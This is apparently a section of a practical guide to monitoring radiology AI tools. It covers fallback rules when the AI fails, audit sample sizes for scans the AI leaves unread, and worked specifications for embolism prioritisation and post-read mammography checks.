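### When the AI is down or cannot read the scan

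The safe default depends on the role. With prioritisation, staff go back to ordering scans by clinical urgency and arrival time. With routing, rule-out, deferral or an independent second reader, every scan needs the full number of human readers. With a concurrent aid or a post-read check, the ordinary read is still valid, and staff record that the AI did not contribute.

This default is hard to follow for a programme that has already reduced its staff. If a service screens 1,000 women a week and routing normally saves 44% of its 2,000 reads, a week without AI adds 880 reads. The specification should state who will do them or how long the scans may wait.

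Staff may not notice a partial failure. The IT fault in GEMINI, which affected 29% of the women, came from old code that ended a mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. A daily count of eligible scans and AI results would reveal a gap that large within days.

For every scan, the department should log the software version, the threshold, the output, the time it arrived and what the radiologist did with it. Otherwise, nobody can determine whether the AI missed the disease, delivered its result too late or gave a correct warning that someone dismissed.

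### What to monitor in each role

| Role | Main measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation | Waits of patients whose disease the AI missed | Match positive reports with unflagged scans |
| Routing | Disease missed on scans with one reader | Give a random sample a second read; follow up all patients |
| Rule-out | Disease in audited unread scans | Have radiologists read a random sample; follow up all patients |
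| Deferral | The same, plus the share of automatic recalls that find disease | Add the results of further tests |
| Concurrent aid | Disease missed on unmarked scans | Follow up patients; read a sample without AI |
| Post-read check | Accepted and rejected alerts, with outcomes | Log each decision and follow both groups |
| Independent second reader, with arbitration | Correct AI recalls that arbitrators overruled | Follow up patients; check that the AI marked the right place |

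Most of these measures depend on knowing who had the disease. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that this information is often late, expensive or never available, and proposes statistical tests that compare data from before and after deployment, including tests for a change in the patients themselves. Such a change is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the AI has become less accurate.

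Checking AI results against radiology reports takes less work. Assess-AI, the US registry, uses a language model to extract diagnoses from reports, and the American College of Radiology tells each site how often its AI results agree with those diagnoses. But a report can be wrong, as *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* illustrates. An AI tool flagged 27 of 1,534 heart CT scans for embolism. Software that searched the reports found an embolism in only 10 of the 27, which would mean that 37% of the flags were right. When the researchers reread the other 17 scans, they confirmed 12 more embolisms, so the true figure was 81%. Radiologists had missed 10 of the 12, and the search software had overlooked the other two in the reports.

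A department that judged the AI by how often it agreed with the radiologists' reports would have blamed it for the radiologists' mistakes. Departments should therefore have someone reread the scans where the AI and the report disagree. Only a random audit or follow-up can find the scans where both were wrong.

### How many unread scans to audit

When AI is used for rule-out, there is no radiologist's report to compare with its result. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal, because staff report too few device problems for complaints to be a reliable warning.

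If auditors check n randomly chosen unread scans and find no disease, the upper 95% limit on the share of unread scans with disease is about 3/n. This is because, if the true share is p, the chance of finding no disease in n scans is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If auditors check 6,000 scans and find no disease, the limit is about 3/6,000, or 0.5 per 1,000. The limit is higher if they find any.

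| Diseased scans found among 6,000 | Observed rate per 1,000 | Upper 95% limit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.29 |

In the Spanish AITIC trial, rule-out would probably have missed 11 cancers in 19,917 unread scans, or 0.55 per 1,000. An audit of 6,000 unread scans that finds no missed cancers is therefore barely enough to show that a programme has a lower miss rate.

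The audit also takes time. A programme that leaves 20,000 scans unread each year and audits one in ten needs three years to audit 6,000. By then it has left 60,000 scans unread, and a miss rate just under the limit would mean almost 30 missed cancers. Auditing only scans just below the threshold would probably find more disease per hour, but the 3/n limit would then not apply to all the unread scans.

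The calculation assumes that the auditor finds all the disease in the scans she reads. If she finds only half, the limit doubles to 1 per 1,000. This is a realistic concern because radiologists and AI tend to miss the same cancers, and an auditor who knows the AI has cleared every scan has little reason to expect any. The department can reduce the problem by mixing audit scans into ordinary worklists without marking them, which would also keep radiologists used to seeing normal scans.

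Follow-up is needed because it can find disease that both the AI and the auditor missed, and it covers all 60,000 women instead of 6,000. But it is slow, and a cancer that appears two years later may not have been visible on the original scan, so experts have to review that scan before counting the cancer as an AI miss.

### A completed example for embolism prioritisation

The time limits in this table and the next are illustrative, and a department should set its own from its past waits and staffing.

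| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Permitted role | Reorder CT scans for suspected embolism; a radiologist reads every scan |
| Prohibited uses | Discharging a patient, or withholding treatment, because a scan has no flag |
| Threshold | The manufacturer's setting; only the AI governance group may approve a change or a new version |
| AI output | A priority flag as soon as it is ready, with no marks on the image |
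| Unflagged scan | Shown as "no priority flag" or "not analysed" |
| Longest wait | 60 minutes from the end of the scan; then it goes to the front and staff call a named radiologist |
| Disagreements | The radiologist's report stands; a colleague reviews rejected flags within a day |
| Record | Flag, software version, and times of scan, AI result, opening and report |
| AI down or scan out of scope | Clinical urgency, then order of arrival; the 60-minute limit still applies |
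| Stop rule | Suspend sorting if embolisms the AI missed wait longer than embolisms did before installation |

The one-hour limit is workable here because it applies only to scans for suspected embolism, which are usually a small part of the queue. Clinical urgency should outrank the AI's flag, so that an unstable patient with another emergency doesn't wait behind a stable patient with a possible clot.

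Suppose the department does 3,000 of these scans a year and has the same mix of results as the US health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied. Its radiologists would diagnose about 48 embolisms a year that the AI had not flagged, and would reject about 51 flags. Reviewing the rejected flags would be a small task, at about one a week. Waits matter most for the patients with unflagged embolisms, but there would be only about four of them a month, so a monthly average would vary too much by chance. The department should review each long wait individually and calculate percentiles of the waits once a year.

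Staff can find these patients without special software by searching reports for words such as "embolus" and "filling defect", then reading each report they find, as *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* did.

The department should also count how many flags arrive before a radiologist opens the scan. In that health system, almost none did. If the same is true here, the tool does almost nothing to prioritise scans, however accurate it is.

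### A completed example for a post-read mammography check

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Permitted role | Check mammograms that double reading has cleared |
| Prohibited uses | Cancelling a recall; replacing a reader |
| Threshold | Set to give alerts for about 8% of women; only the AI governance group may change it |
| AI output | Mark and score, released after the double-reading decision is locked |
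| Unflagged scan | The double-reading result stands, with no message that the AI found it normal |
| Longest wait | Review within five working days, before the result letter goes out |
| Disagreements | Two senior readers who did not read the case, with earlier mammograms |
| Record | Provisional and final opinions, reason for dismissal, test results, later cancers |
| AI down or scan out of scope | The double-reading result stands, recorded as "not checked" |
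| Stop rule | Pause alerts and investigate if weekly numbers leave the expected range |

The 8% comes from GEMINI's higher threshold. For every 10,000 women screened a year, that threshold would lead to about 820 alerts, 42 extra recalls and 9 extra cancers detected.

The panel would dismiss about 780 alerts. In Kelly and colleagues' study of past mammograms, about one in 24 women whom the AI flagged but whose original screening found no cancer were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. At that rate, about 33 of the 780 dismissed alerts would be followed by a cancer diagnosis. Experts should check whether the AI had marked the site of the cancer in each of these cases.

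For the weekly stop rule, the programme can use statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes as an option for AI. The programme would set limits around the normal variation in a measurement and investigate any result outside them. With 200 women a week and an 8% alert rate, it would expect 16 alerts a week, and the number would nearly always fall between 5 and 27 if the underlying rate hadn't changed. A fault that doubled the number to 32 would probably be visible in the first week. A rise from 16 to 20 would take about two months to detect.

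Differences between groups of women take much longer to detect. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a programme needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in a group to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. They say this takes 10,000 to 15,000 exams, but at their own detection rate of 8 per 1,000 it would take about 19,000 to 25,000. A programme of this size would need at least two years to do that many exams across all women, and far longer for a minority group.

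### What the rules cost

Such a check takes little reading time. GEMINI's panel finished 63% of its reviews within 30 seconds, and if every timed review took the longest time in its recorded band, the total would be about 18 hours for 11 cancers. Staff time would be two or three times that if the panel members worked together. One reader would take about 100 hours to audit 6,000 unread mammograms, at the average of 59 seconds per read that de Vries and colleagues cite.

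The burden of alerts can be heavier. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, the AI sent 861 more women's mammograms to the consensus conference, which led to 149 more recalls and found 10 more cancers. That is about 86 extra discussions and 15 extra recalls per additional cancer. A specification should set limits on these ratios in advance, because panels that see almost only false alarms may start dismissing alerts out of habit.

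Detailed rules can also make a department slow to respond. If only a committee may change a threshold, a tool that suddenly flags twice as many scans could run for weeks until the next meeting. Under the parameter, practices should decide who may take a tool offline. For prioritisation and post-read checks, any senior radiologist could be allowed to do so, while restarting the tool would need the committee's approval. Switching off routing or rule-out is harder, because other people then have to read the scans.

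Equipment changes cause a similar conflict. De Vries and colleagues paused changes to the mammography machines during GEMINI because they may affect the AI. A hospital cannot pause changes for years, so it needs a short retest after each scanner or software update, which small departments may struggle to staff. The Mayo Clinic has released 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice, but Cook, Klug and colleagues there found few published accounts of practical monitoring to learn from (*State of the AI*, 2026).
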